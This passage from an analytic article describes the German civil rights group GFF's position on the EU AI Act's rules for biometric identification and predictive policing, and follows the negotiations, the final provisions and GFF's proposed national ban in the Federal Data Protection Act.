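# The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte on the EU AI Act and biometric surveillance

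## GFF, its allies and the negotiations on the AI Act

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, or Society for Civil Rights) is a Berlin non-profit that defends fundamental rights mainly through court cases. A group of friends and activists founded it in 2015. GFF opposes face recognition in public places, and since 2024 it has urged German lawmakers to ban what the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act still permits. The EU institutions negotiated the Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, from April 2021 to March 2024, and police use of biometric systems was one of the points they disputed longest. GFF's allies did most of the public arguing during the negotiations.

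GFF practises strategic litigation, choosing cases whose outcome will bind the authorities well beyond the people who sue. *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), which GFF wrote about itself for the European network EDRi, traces the idea to its president, Ulf Buermeyer, who at Columbia Law School had studied how American groups use the courts to protect digital rights. GFF went public in 2016, hired its first employee in 2017 and had around 15 paid staff by 2020. That year it won its best-known case up to then, in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law under which Germany's foreign intelligence service tapped internet traffic worldwide. The court also recognised for the first time that German fundamental rights protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance. GFF does comment on bills, but an organisation of this type does much of its work once a law exists and someone can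 challenge it, which may help to explain why GFF left so few traces in the drafting of the AI Act.

### What the dispute was about

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait, voice or other bodily traits with a database. *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, takes nearly the same definition from Article 3 of the Act. An example is a station camera that compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the owner takes part and the phone does not search a crowd.

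The Act calls biometric identification "real-time", or live, when it happens without significant delay, so police can stop a person who is still in front of the camera. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post-remote", uses recorded material, so investigators can find out days or months later who attended a demonstration. Campaigners use the term "biometric mass surveillance", which does not appear in the Act, for any biometric system that captures everyone in a place rather than chosen suspects.

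The AI Act's rules for a system depend on its level of risk. Article 5 bans some practices completely and others except for specified police uses. High-risk systems, one step below, remain legal as long as makers and users meet duties such as human oversight and registration in an EU database. Other systems have lighter transparency duties or none. The negotiators therefore had to decide which biometric uses to include in Article 5 and how many exceptions to give the police.

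### Reclaim Your Face

Pressure for a complete ban began before there was a bill. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that started in 2020, calls on the EU to outlaw biometric mass surveillance. Staff of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of some 50 digital-rights organisations, coordinate the campaign. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Transparency* (2021), the campaign had 22 lead organisations and 32 partners at the end of March 2021.

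On 1 April 2021, three weeks before the Commission presented its proposal, 52 organisations wrote to Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders in *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021). They asked for a ban, without exceptions, on the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in publicly accessible spaces. EU data protection law already prohibits the processing of biometric data in principle, but the signatories argued that exemptions had left this prohibition with little effect, because companies and authorities invoked consent and police invoked a clause allowing whatever is "strictly necessary". Challenging each system separately did not help much either. Campaigners in Italy got one shut down in Como, but the same use then appeared in Turin.

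The campaign also ran a European Citizens' Initiative, a procedure in which one million signatures oblige the Commission to consider a request for legislation. It fell far short of that number. The initiative had just over 43,500 signatures according to the April letter. Reclaim Your Face's *SUCCESS! New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) reported almost 30,000 signatures from Germans by November 2021. That was probably about half of the total at the time. The last count published in the campaign's joint letters, from May 2022, is "over 70,000", or about seven per cent of the requirement; the letters give no final official total. EDRi later spoke of a quarter of a million supporters, but that figure covers everyone who backed the campaign's demand and is not a count of signatures on the initiative.

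### The proposal, the German promise and the Council

The European Commission published its draft AI Act, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates*, on 21 April 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*, the draft prohibited four practices: distorting people's behaviour, exploiting the vulnerable, social scoring, and live identification in public places. The last prohibition applied only to law enforcement and had exceptions. *AI proposal*, a press release by Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended face surveillance by citing the need to look for missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer rejected that justification.

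Civil society groups responded on 30 November 2021 with *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), drafted by EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups. They wanted the ban to cover all users, private or public, and both live and retrospective identification. They also wanted the exceptions deleted and crime prediction by police added to Article 5. The text gives the number of organisations as 114, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), published the same day, gives it as EDRi and 119 others. On 1 March 2022, 45 groups, many of which had joined the November statement, published a separate appeal on prediction, *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* (2022).

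Germany looked like the campaign's best hope among the governments. On 24 November 2021 the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats published a coalition agreement that promised to rule out biometric recognition in public under European law and to reject biometric recording for surveillance purposes. Reclaim Your Face celebrated this as the strongest commitment in Europe so far. Because the promise concerned European law, its value depended on how the German government acted in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council's drafts were moving in the opposite direction. Statewatch reported that a text circulated by the Council Presidency that month took "crime analytics", software that searches large data sets for hidden connections, off the high-risk list.

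The campaign turned to Parliament with *Will you prohibit biometric mass surveillance in the AI Act* (2022), a letter of 10 May. In it, 53 organisations argued that the Commission's prohibition could do harm as it stood, because its many exceptions would in practice provide a legal basis for things that data protection law ought already to prevent. On 8 November, in AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), 24 organisations reminded the German government of its promise. They named four gaps in the Council's latest draft: it banned only live identification, bound only police and those acting for them, contained a list of exceptions, and would not apply where a state invoked national security.

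A German position paper for the Council has the same date as that letter. According to Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology site that relied on a copy obtained by the campaign group Digitalcourage, the government argued for exceptions that would allow some biometric surveillance. But EDRi wrote in mid-2023 that Germany and Austria had openly disagreed with the Council's position on wide use of these systems. Both accounts can be true if the government accepted some exceptions but found the majority's list too long. Either way, the government had moved away from the full exclusion in its coalition agreement.

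The Council settled its position in December 2022, with broader exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification than the Commission had proposed. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, police, border, immigration and asylum authorities would be able to use live identification on a person who refused to be identified during a check or could not prove their identity. The ban would not apply in prisons or border control areas because they would not count as public spaces. The governments also added the national security exclusion.

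### Parliament and the trilogue

Before Parliament took its own position, 76 organisations repeated the call for a full ban in EDRi's *European Parliament* (2023). Parliament's version gave them much of what they wanted. It passed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The text banned live identification in public outright, and retrospective identification except by police with a judge's authorisation. It also banned predictive policing, biometric sorting of people by sensitive traits, untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools.

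The biometric bans were less secure than the 499 votes suggest. Members voted on several of them separately, and EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) reports majorities of between 38 and 94 votes. The centre-right European People's Party had tried and failed to reopen the deal to add exceptions for terrorist attacks and missing people.

Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the Act behind closed doors in the trilogue. About 150 organisations backed Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* in July 2023. In September, 115 organisations and individuals signed *An die EU-Rechtsgeber\*innen* (2023), an appeal on police technology that asked lawmakers to remove the national security exclusion. On 28 September the heads of Amnesty International in Germany and of AlgorithmWatch,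 a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, wrote to the responsible German ministers, urging them not to let the regulation become full of loopholes (Beeko and Spielkamp, 2023). On 29 November Amnesty International (2023) published a last letter warning the governments not to turn the Act into an enabler of mass surveillance.

The governments' aims are unusually well documented because the news site netzpolitik.org published a text that the Council had presented during the talks. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* compares it with Parliament's demands. The Council proposed to classify retrospective identification as high-risk and require those deploying it to notify the supervisory authorities, but not to prohibit it. The text allowed live identification for three purposes: finding certain victims, averting serious threats, and locating people suspected or convicted of any of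 19 kinds of crime, from terrorism to the trafficking of cultural goods. The part on live identification already reflected discussions with the other institutions, so it is weaker evidence of what the governments would have chosen alone. The Council also wanted "crime analytics" off the high-risk list, as its Presidency had two years earlier.

The most revealing passage concerns sorting people by race, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation. The Council wanted to permit this where the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat, and a note in the draft gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. France had explained the reasoning more openly. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* quotes a French government paper of 24 November 2023 that called it very important to keep the possibility of searching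 for a person who expresses a religious belief or political opinion. The governments' case was that police look for suspects by whatever marks them out, and a ban would take away a means of doing so. Campaigners saw the same capability as a way to single out believers and protesters.

After more than 30 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* announced bans on untargeted scraping, on biometric categorisation by sensitive traits and on emotion recognition at work and in education. The emotion recognition ban followed the Council's narrower wording. Police could still use live identification for limited purposes, with prior judicial authorisation. Retrospective identification was to be allowed only in searches for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. That limit was dropped during the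 technical drafting, as Patrick Breyer, the campaign's ally in Parliament, complained in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, and the adopted Act refers only to a criminal offence.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. On the same day, 17 German organisations asked the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to go further. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024) pointed out that the Act expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules for both live and retrospective identification. The Council's own list had included this freedom for retrospective identification, as a counterpart to its refusal of a ban. The organisations argued that the coalition should now pass a national ban, since it had failed to get one at European level.

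### Where GFF stood

GFF had close ties to nearly all the organisations discussed here. GFF's *Even stronger together* states that the organisation has been a full member of EDRi since April 2019 and is an associate member of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). In September 2021, GFF formed the F5 alliance on digital policy with AlgorithmWatch, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, Reporters Without Borders and Wikimedia Germany.

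Under the current rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, each member has an equal voice in the network's political positions and a vote in its general assembly, and agrees to support its campaigns on a best-effort basis. As a member, GFF could therefore help shape EDRi's line on the AI Act, but membership alone does not establish that it did. A position that EDRi took in its own name does not count as a statement by GFF.

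EDRi and Liberties both lead Reclaim Your Face, but GFF is not on the campaign website's list of leaders and partners, and only organisations on that list officially belong to the campaign. GFF is also missing from the campaign's November 2021 list of German members, which includes GFF's F5 partner AlgorithmWatch. The joint letters show a similar pattern.

| Date | Subject or addressee | Signatories | GFF's networks and F5 partners among them | GFF |
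|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2021 | Commissioner Reynders | 52 organisations | EDRi, Liberties, AlgorithmWatch | No |
| 30 November 2021 | Fundamental rights in the Act | 114 to 120 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch | No |
| 1 March 2022 | Predictive policing | 45 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch | No |
| 10 May 2022 | Members of the European Parliament | 53 organisations | EDRi, Liberties, AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia Germany | No |
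| 8 November 2022 | German government | 24 | AlgorithmWatch | Not established |
| April 2023 | European Parliament | 76 | EDRi, Liberties, AlgorithmWatch, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany | No |
| July 2023 | Trilogue | About 150 | EDRi, Liberties, AlgorithmWatch, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany | No |
| September 2023 | Police technology | 115, including individuals | EDRi, Liberties, AlgorithmWatch, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany | No |
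| 29 November 2023 | Governments in the Council | 15 | EDRi, AlgorithmWatch | No |
| 13 March 2024 | Bundestag | 17 | AlgorithmWatch, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, Wikimedia Germany | No |

The Chaos Computer Club, Digitalcourage and Digitale Gesellschaft, which like GFF are German members of EDRi, repeatedly signed in their own names alongside the network. GFF may have left the signing to EDRi. A division of labour in which AlgorithmWatch took on the AI Act and GFF the courts would also fit the pattern, but there is no record of one in these letters or on GFF's page about its networks.

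GFF's documented part in the negotiations was small. No statement of its own on the Act's biometric rules has surfaced from 2021 to 2023, though it may have commented in the press or contributed to EDRi's work without signing separately. The earliest traceable text is *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (Ruf 2024), an opinion of 20 June 2024 that GFF's Simone Ruf wrote for the Bundestag's interior committee on a bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). At the committee's hearing four days later, Ruf and Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club both called for a ban on biometric surveillance in the BDSG, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers call for bans on biometric surveillance*.

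## The case for banning live and retrospective face recognition

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits police from using live identification in publicly accessible places such as streets, shopping centres and stadiums. The final text, PE-CONS 24/24 of the Council of the EU, has three exemptions. Police may search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, from murder to sabotage and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

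An exemption applies only if a member state passes a law permitting it, and a state may permit all, some or none of them. Police need authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits of time and place. In an urgent case they can start at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

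Article 26(10), on retrospective identification, is much looser. Any criminal offence is enough, and police searching for a suspect or a convicted person can request authorisation up to 48 hours after they begin. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. The Act therefore doesn't require a detective to ask a judge before running a camera image of an unknown burglar against a photo database. It does rule out untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

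The live ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the conditions for retrospective searches do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act. Authorities whose systems were on the market before that date have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

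Because the rules for live and retrospective recognition differ so much, the boundary between them matters. The Act counts recognition after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. On that reading, police who wait until a demonstration has dispersed can use the looser rules for retrospective recognition. The guidelines are not binding, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its overview *Prohibited practices* on them.

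The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, this exclusion covers the prohibited practices too, so an intelligence service could use live identification without breaching Article 5. A system that police also use against ordinary crime should still fall under the Act, because it is not used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes.

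### What GFF and its allies made of the result

In its opinion for the Bundestag's interior committee, GFF states that the Act prohibits only a small part of biometric identification in public. According to Ruf, this is because the ban covers only live systems, binds only law enforcement, and has exceptions. Law enforcement here includes preventing threats to public security, so the ban is wider than the term suggests.

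Ruf's other main point is that the Act does not authorise a system merely by not prohibiting it. The Act sets requirements for these systems, but a German police force also needs a German law that permits the intrusion, and Ruf found none. Recital 38 supports this point for live identification, stating that the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis for processing the data. Press reports and answers to questions in state parliaments had shown that German police were using such systems anyway. Authorities relied on a combination of provisions on observation and data matching in the Code of Criminal Procedure. Ruf considers these provisions too unspecific, even together, to justify such a serious intrusion.

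In its programme for the 2024 European election, GFF's alliance Bündnis F5 wrote that the Act excludes some especially critical uses, such as social scoring, but leaves many gaps in protection, above all in law enforcement, the military and migration. The programme's chapter on AI does not mention face recognition. In its entry in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists, *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (Lobbyregister, 2024), the alliance complains of serious deficits in the protection of fundamental rights and names AlgorithmWatch as the member working to correct them. This is some evidence that GFF left work on the Act to AlgorithmWatch.

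EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), which GFF did not sign, is harsher. It calls the bans "full of holes" and the national security exclusion a get-out-of-jail-free card. It also repeats the campaign's earlier warning that governments could use the list of exemptions as a template. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by contrast, describes the three exceptions on that list as narrow. Both descriptions are defensible, because the conditions for a single use are strict, but to be ready for an imminent threat, police would need suitable cameras and software already in place.

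### Anonymity, protest and people who do not match

GFF's argument starts with the loss of anonymity. People cannot change their faces the way they can change a password, so a system that recognises faces in public can identify anyone, anywhere. According to Ruf, authorities or companies could then compile profiles of people's movements. Because the places people visit reveal a lot about them, these profiles would also expose their political views, sexual orientation or health. Larger biometric databases would also make data theft more damaging.

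A defender of the Act can answer that Article 5 lets police look only for a particular person, for a limited time and in a limited area, and does not let them use the system to name everyone else in the crowd. This is a good answer for a single live search under judicial control. It is a weaker answer to the fear that police will be allowed to use the equipment for more purposes once it is in place, although that fear concerns what future legislatures might do rather than what the rules now allow.

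The next premise is that people who expect that someone could identify them at a demonstration may stay away, even if they have done nothing wrong. The EU legislators accept this in recital 32 of the Act, which states that live identification can evoke a feeling of constant surveillance and indirectly dissuade people from exercising their freedom of assembly. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give this effect. Ruf relies on a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court and on legal and expert literature, but gives no estimate of how many people would stay at home. A government could argue, also without measurements, that clear, well-known limits would reassure most of them.

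GFF also argues that a search for one person interferes with the rights of everyone the camera scans. In a 2018 case on automatic number-plate checks in Bavaria, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a comparison affects people's right to informational self-determination even when it produces no match. The court contrasted number plates with highly personal features such as the face, which suggests that face scans are a more serious interference. Ruf adds that secrecy makes the intrusion worse, because people who do not know about a search can hardly challenge it.

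But the court still allowed number-plate checks if their purpose was weighty enough and the law authorizing them was precise enough. The ruling therefore gives GFF a strong argument against using face recognition without a specific law, and a weaker one for a ban without exceptions.

The hardest cases for GFF are the ones von der Leyen and the European People's Party raised during the negotiations. If a child has disappeared, or police have solid evidence that a known attacker is on the way to a station, scanning many faces for a few hours may seem a small intrusion. Ruf's opinion does not discuss these cases one by one, but responds that the systems make too many mistakes to help the police. EDRi argues that police have many other methods, and that a search that scans every passer-by cannot be called "targeted". The Act's legislators disagreed about that word, since they used it to describe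 a permitted search. For these emergencies, GFF's case depends heavily on how well the technology works.

### How often the systems are wrong

Ruf calls the systems highly error-prone and writes that they misidentify non-white, non-binary and transgender people especially often. One of the studies cited, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), is poor evidence for this claim. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed whether a face was male or female. They erred on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. That was an important finding about bias, but guessing a person's gender is a different task from finding the person in a database. The study also used only two gender categories, so it cannot show how the programs treat non-binary people.

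Tests of actual recognition have had more mixed results. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2019 that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for some demographic groups than for others, but that some of the best algorithms showed no detectable difference when searching a database. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the live system that London's police use. The system recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watch list who walked past. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 people on it, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. At the setting the police used, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At more lenient settings, Black people triggered more false alarms.

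Germany's best-known trial took place in 2017 and 2018 at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where cameras scanned passengers for a few hundred volunteers. The federal interior ministry declared the trial a success, with a hit rate above 80 per cent and a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The Chaos Computer Club, which Ruf cites, concluded that it was not.

A false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent can still produce many false alarms. If 100,000 people each pass the cameras once in a day, there could be up to 100. If ten of those people are wanted, a system with a hit rate of 80 per cent finds eight of them, so with 100 false alarms, only about 8 in 108 alarms are correct. The British rates give quite different results for the same station.

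| Rates used | False alarms per day | Wanted people found, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Südkreuz, ministry's limits (2018) | Up to 100 | 8 | About 7% in the worst case |
| British test, 10,000 on the list (2023) | About 17 | About 9 | About a third |
| British test, 1,000 on the list (2023) | About 2 | About 9 | About four in five |

The last column depends heavily on the number of wanted people, which is an assumption. If only one of them passed, most alarms would be false even with the better system and the longer list. This also explains why EDRi's guide says that police face recognition in London was accurate only about 19 per cent of the time. An independent review of the London trials in 2019 confirmed 8 of 42 matches as correct. The 19 per cent is the share of alarms that were correct, and it does not mean that the system misread four faces in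 five.

GFF's premise therefore holds for older systems, long watch lists and lenient settings, but not for every use. It is weakest when police are searching for a missing child, because the watch list has one entry and a false alarm leads to a short conversation with an officer. The consequences are worse when armed police stop someone they mistake for a terrorist.

Part of the discrimination argument does not depend on accuracy. Ruf points out that if police fill the watch list from their own databases, groups that officers already stop and record more often will also face more matches and more checks. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would reproduce that pattern. Better accuracy also makes the loss of anonymity more complete, so GFF's case for a ban is safer if it rests on surveillance rather than errors.

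Ruf cites one German precedent to question whether the technology is useful. In 2019 Saxony created a police power meant to permit biometric identification in public places. The state let it lapse after the first evaluation that the law required, because it had not proved effective. One state's experience cannot show that the technology never works, but it does show that a legislature can give up such a power after testing it. The Saxon power also seems to conflict with EDRi's statement that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live public face recognition, unless it covered only recorded images.

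### Why GFF would ban retrospective searches too

In recital 32, the Act's legislators justified their stricter treatment of live identification by arguing that it has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. If a camera flags the wrong person, officers may be holding that person a minute later. With recorded material, an investigator can compare the images again and look for other evidence before police approach anyone.

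Ruf accepts that locating a person on the spot may be a risk specific to live systems, but names other risks specific to recordings. A search of stored footage can reconstruct where someone went over weeks or months, whereas a live search captures a moment. Retrospective searches also give authorities a reason to keep recordings for longer. People at a demonstration have to consider that the footage may be searched in the future, including under laws that do not exist yet. Nothing in the technology guarantees the checks, so they happen only if a law requires them.

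EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) had made much the same argument before the negotiators agreed on the text. It argued that live and retrospective recognition do not differ in any way relevant to human rights, and gave the example that authorities could later trace journalists' meetings with sources.

Ruf shows convincingly that timing is a poor measure of how deeply a search intrudes, but not that all retrospective searches are equally serious. Comparing one image of a robber with a database of convicted offenders reveals little about anyone else, far less than running a month of footage from a whole city through the same software. The criteria that Ruf takes from the Federal Constitutional Court would distinguish these cases: the kind and amount of data, the number of people affected, whether they gave any cause for suspicion, secrecy, legal remedies, and the risk of error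 and discrimination. Applied consistently, these criteria support strict limits on the length and breadth of searches at least as well as they support a complete ban.

### A ban in the Federal Data Protection Act

GFF asked the Bundestag to write the ban into the BDSG, and Ruf supplied the wording. The main clause would prohibit processing personal data with remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible places. It would appear twice, in the part of the BDSG that supplements the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in the part on police and criminal justice. The clause has no exceptions and does not distinguish between live and retrospective identification.

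Articles 5(5) and 26(10) of the Act permit stricter national rules, and the open letter of March 2024 had invoked this permission. The GDPR also allows additional national limits on biometric data. A ban on live identification by police would mostly confirm existing law, because such use stays unlawful until Germany passes a law to permit it. EDRi warned that lawmakers might dismiss a ban limited to such use as redundant. GFF's version would add much more by also covering recordings and private users.

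Article 5(1)(h) binds only law enforcement, so it does not cover a shop or stadium operator that identifies visitors. The Act's ban on untargeted scraping limits some private face-search services, but a company could still recognise people by their gait or voice, or collect images selectively. Ruf doubts that any private use could satisfy the exceptions to the GDPR's own prohibition and wants an explicit ban to settle the matter. EDRi is more confident that the existing rules exclude private use, and according to recital 39 of the Act, data protection authorities have issued prohibitions on this basis.

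Further clauses in GFF's draft would stop authorities from reusing data that someone else had collected lawfully. If a German state allowed its police to use face recognition to prevent dangers, a match might later interest detectives in a criminal case. The Code of Criminal Procedure restricts the use of such data as evidence, but according to Ruf it does not stop detectives from treating the match as a lead, as GFF's draft would.

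The plan's greatest weakness is that the federal parliament cannot impose the ban on state police when they act to prevent danger, as Ruf acknowledges. The German constitution leaves that task mainly to the states. The ban would bind federal authorities, and it would bind state police when they investigate crimes, because the Code of Criminal Procedure extends the police part of the BDSG to them. But state police looking for a missing child or trying to avert an attack would generally be acting to prevent danger. GFF's ban would therefore not cover them in the situations where the case for face recognition is strongest, and each state would have to decide for itself whether to ban it.

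The BDSG also gives way to more specific federal laws. Ruf considers this harmless as long as no such law permits biometric identification. However, a later majority could pass one, which would override the ban without anyone having to repeal it.

The Bundestag did not adopt the proposal. The bill to which GFF wanted to attach it lapsed unfinished when the legislative term ended early in 2025. GFF's entry for the ban, Lobbyregister's *Datenschutz im Bundesdatenschutzgesetz stärken* (2024), was still in the register in July 2026. By then the debate in Germany had shifted to bills that would let police search the internet for faces. GFF's draft might not have prevented such searches, because it uses the Act's definition of a publicly accessible space, which covers only physical places.

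## Predictive policing and police data analysis

Predictive policing means using data to forecast crime. Vieth-Ditlmann's AlgorithmWatch explainer, *Predictive Policing*, describes person-based systems as profiling individuals from past offences, current associates and other factors that correlate with offending. Place-based systems indicate where and when certain crimes are likely. Berlin's kbO system, for example, rates whole neighbourhoods using historical crime data and other statistics.

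Automated data analysis merges police databases and searches them for connections, such as a phone number that appears in two unrelated files, without necessarily forecasting anything. Several German police forces use versions of Gotham, a program by the US company Palantir. According to the monthly Blätter, Hesse put its version, hessenDATA, into regular use in 2018. North Rhine-Westphalia has used its version, DAR, since May 2022, and Bavaria began regular use of VeRA at the end of 2024 after testing it for about two years.

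GFF has challenged automated data analysis in court under the German constitution since 2019. The AI Act would have offered a much narrower legal basis for these challenges, because its ban in this area covers only one kind of forecast.

### The ban in Article 5(1)(d)

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

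Almost every term in this rule narrows its scope. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 state that the rule does not outlaw crime prediction as such. It protects people but generally not companies, and it covers criminal offences but not administrative ones such as petty traffic violations. It also applies only to AI, and Statewatch's *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit* notes that most of the systems it describes use classical statistical methods, so some may not count as AI under the Act.

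The Act takes its broad definition of "profiling" from the GDPR, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. According to the guidelines, applying a group profile to an individual is also profiling, for example when software compares someone with a typical terrorist. Recital 42 of the Act gives examples of personality traits and characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

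Nearly any computer-generated score about a person involves profiling, so the reach of the ban depends on the word "solely". Under the guidelines, other elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful". Without this condition, a police force could avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile.

The exception for human assessments applies only if the assessment is already based on facts before the software is used. In one of the Commission's examples, police are investigating two people who have discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups. They may use software that combines crime forecasts for certain places with number-plate data from the suspects' cars. The guidelines also allow a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to use a risk tool trained on age, income and employment status. These characteristics resemble those in recital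 42, but the judge is assessing a particular person accused of a particular offence.

The civil society appeal of March 2022, which GFF did not sign, had asked for a broader ban covering both person-based and place-based prediction. The argument for treating them the same way is that both use police records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled before. A forecast can send officers back to the same streets, where they record more offences, and those records then seem to confirm the forecast. The argument for the Act's distinction is that place-based prediction does not single out any individual as a suspect.

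### Three tests of the rule

The ban applies if police software gives a resident a high risk score based on age, nationality, address and debts, although nothing connects the resident with a crime. The guidelines include a nearly identical example. According to them, the ban likely also covers a tool that scores children based on the risk levels of their siblings and friends.

It is less certain whether the ban applies if the police add an old conviction. A conviction is an objective fact, but it concerns a past offence, not the one the software is supposed to predict. The guidelines leave such combinations to a case-by-case assessment. If the conviction takes the system outside the ban, the system is high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. The rules for high-risk systems, like those for retrospective face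 recognition, do not apply yet.

Classifying a system as high-risk does not guarantee that it is reliable either. The guidelines cite OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of the opportunities such systems bring. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation later found OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The probation service had used it about 44,000 times a year.

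A map of likely burglary locations, used to plan police patrols, falls outside the ban because it does not assess any individual. It probably falls outside the high-risk rules as well. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that a system that fails to meet all the conditions of the ban will be high-risk, which would include the map if taken literally. But the guidelines apply that label to systems that assess people, which fits the wording of Annex III better. The result changes if software uses the map to score residents, because the guidelines treat a system as person-based when living on a high-crime street raises someone's score.

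The hardest case is software that links a witness to a suspect across databases. For example, someone reports a stolen bicycle, and a year later the software shows investigators that this person's number is in a suspected drug dealer's phone. If the software only displays the connection, the ban does not apply, because it has not predicted an offence. If it also rates the witness as a likely offender, the ban might apply, because the facts that justify suspicion concern the dealer, not the witness. The guidelines say that analysing registers, bank transactions and communications data to find potential human traffickers "could be prohibited" if the software meets all the criteria.

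The high-risk rules lie between these two outcomes. The final Annex III omits the entry for "crime analytics", which the Council had opposed and which would have covered this search directly. It still lists police systems that profile people during investigations, but whether a program "evaluates" a witness by showing a link is open to dispute. A police lawyer could call the link a search result, while a defence lawyer could reply that the program selected this person out of millions of records. If "evaluates" is read narrowly, neither the ban nor the high-risk rules would protect the witness.

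### The judgment of 16 February 2023

German constitutional law protects witnesses whose data the police analyse. GFF and several other organisations lodged constitutional complaints against the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared both states' powers of automated data analysis unconstitutional. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the court declared Hamburg's provision void but gave Hesse time to write a new one, because the police there were already using hessenDATA.

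The court allowed data analysis under conditions that must become stricter as the intrusion on people's rights becomes more serious. It held that analysis can intrude on those rights beyond the original collection of the data, because software can generate new knowledge about a person from old records. Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025) names two main factors that determine how serious the intrusion is: the type and amount of data, and the method of analysis. Using AI or large amounts of data about uninvolved people makes an analysis more intrusive, while leaving out biometric data can make it less intrusive.

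If a law sets few limits on data and methods, police may use the analysis only against a specific danger to especially important interests, such as human life. A legislature can let them use it earlier, to prevent serious crimes, but must then write the main limits into the law itself. Analysing personal data to prevent crime without any specific reason is always unconstitutional. These requirements apply whether or not the software counts as AI or makes a prediction, the two questions that make the AI Act hard to apply to the witness.

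### Palantir for the federal police

In November 2023 the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, asked the Bundestag to reverse the interior ministry's decision on "Bundes-VeRA", a version of the Palantir software for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 74. Sitzung* (2024) records the committee hearing of 22 April 2024 and includes an opinion that Simone Ruf wrote for GFF.

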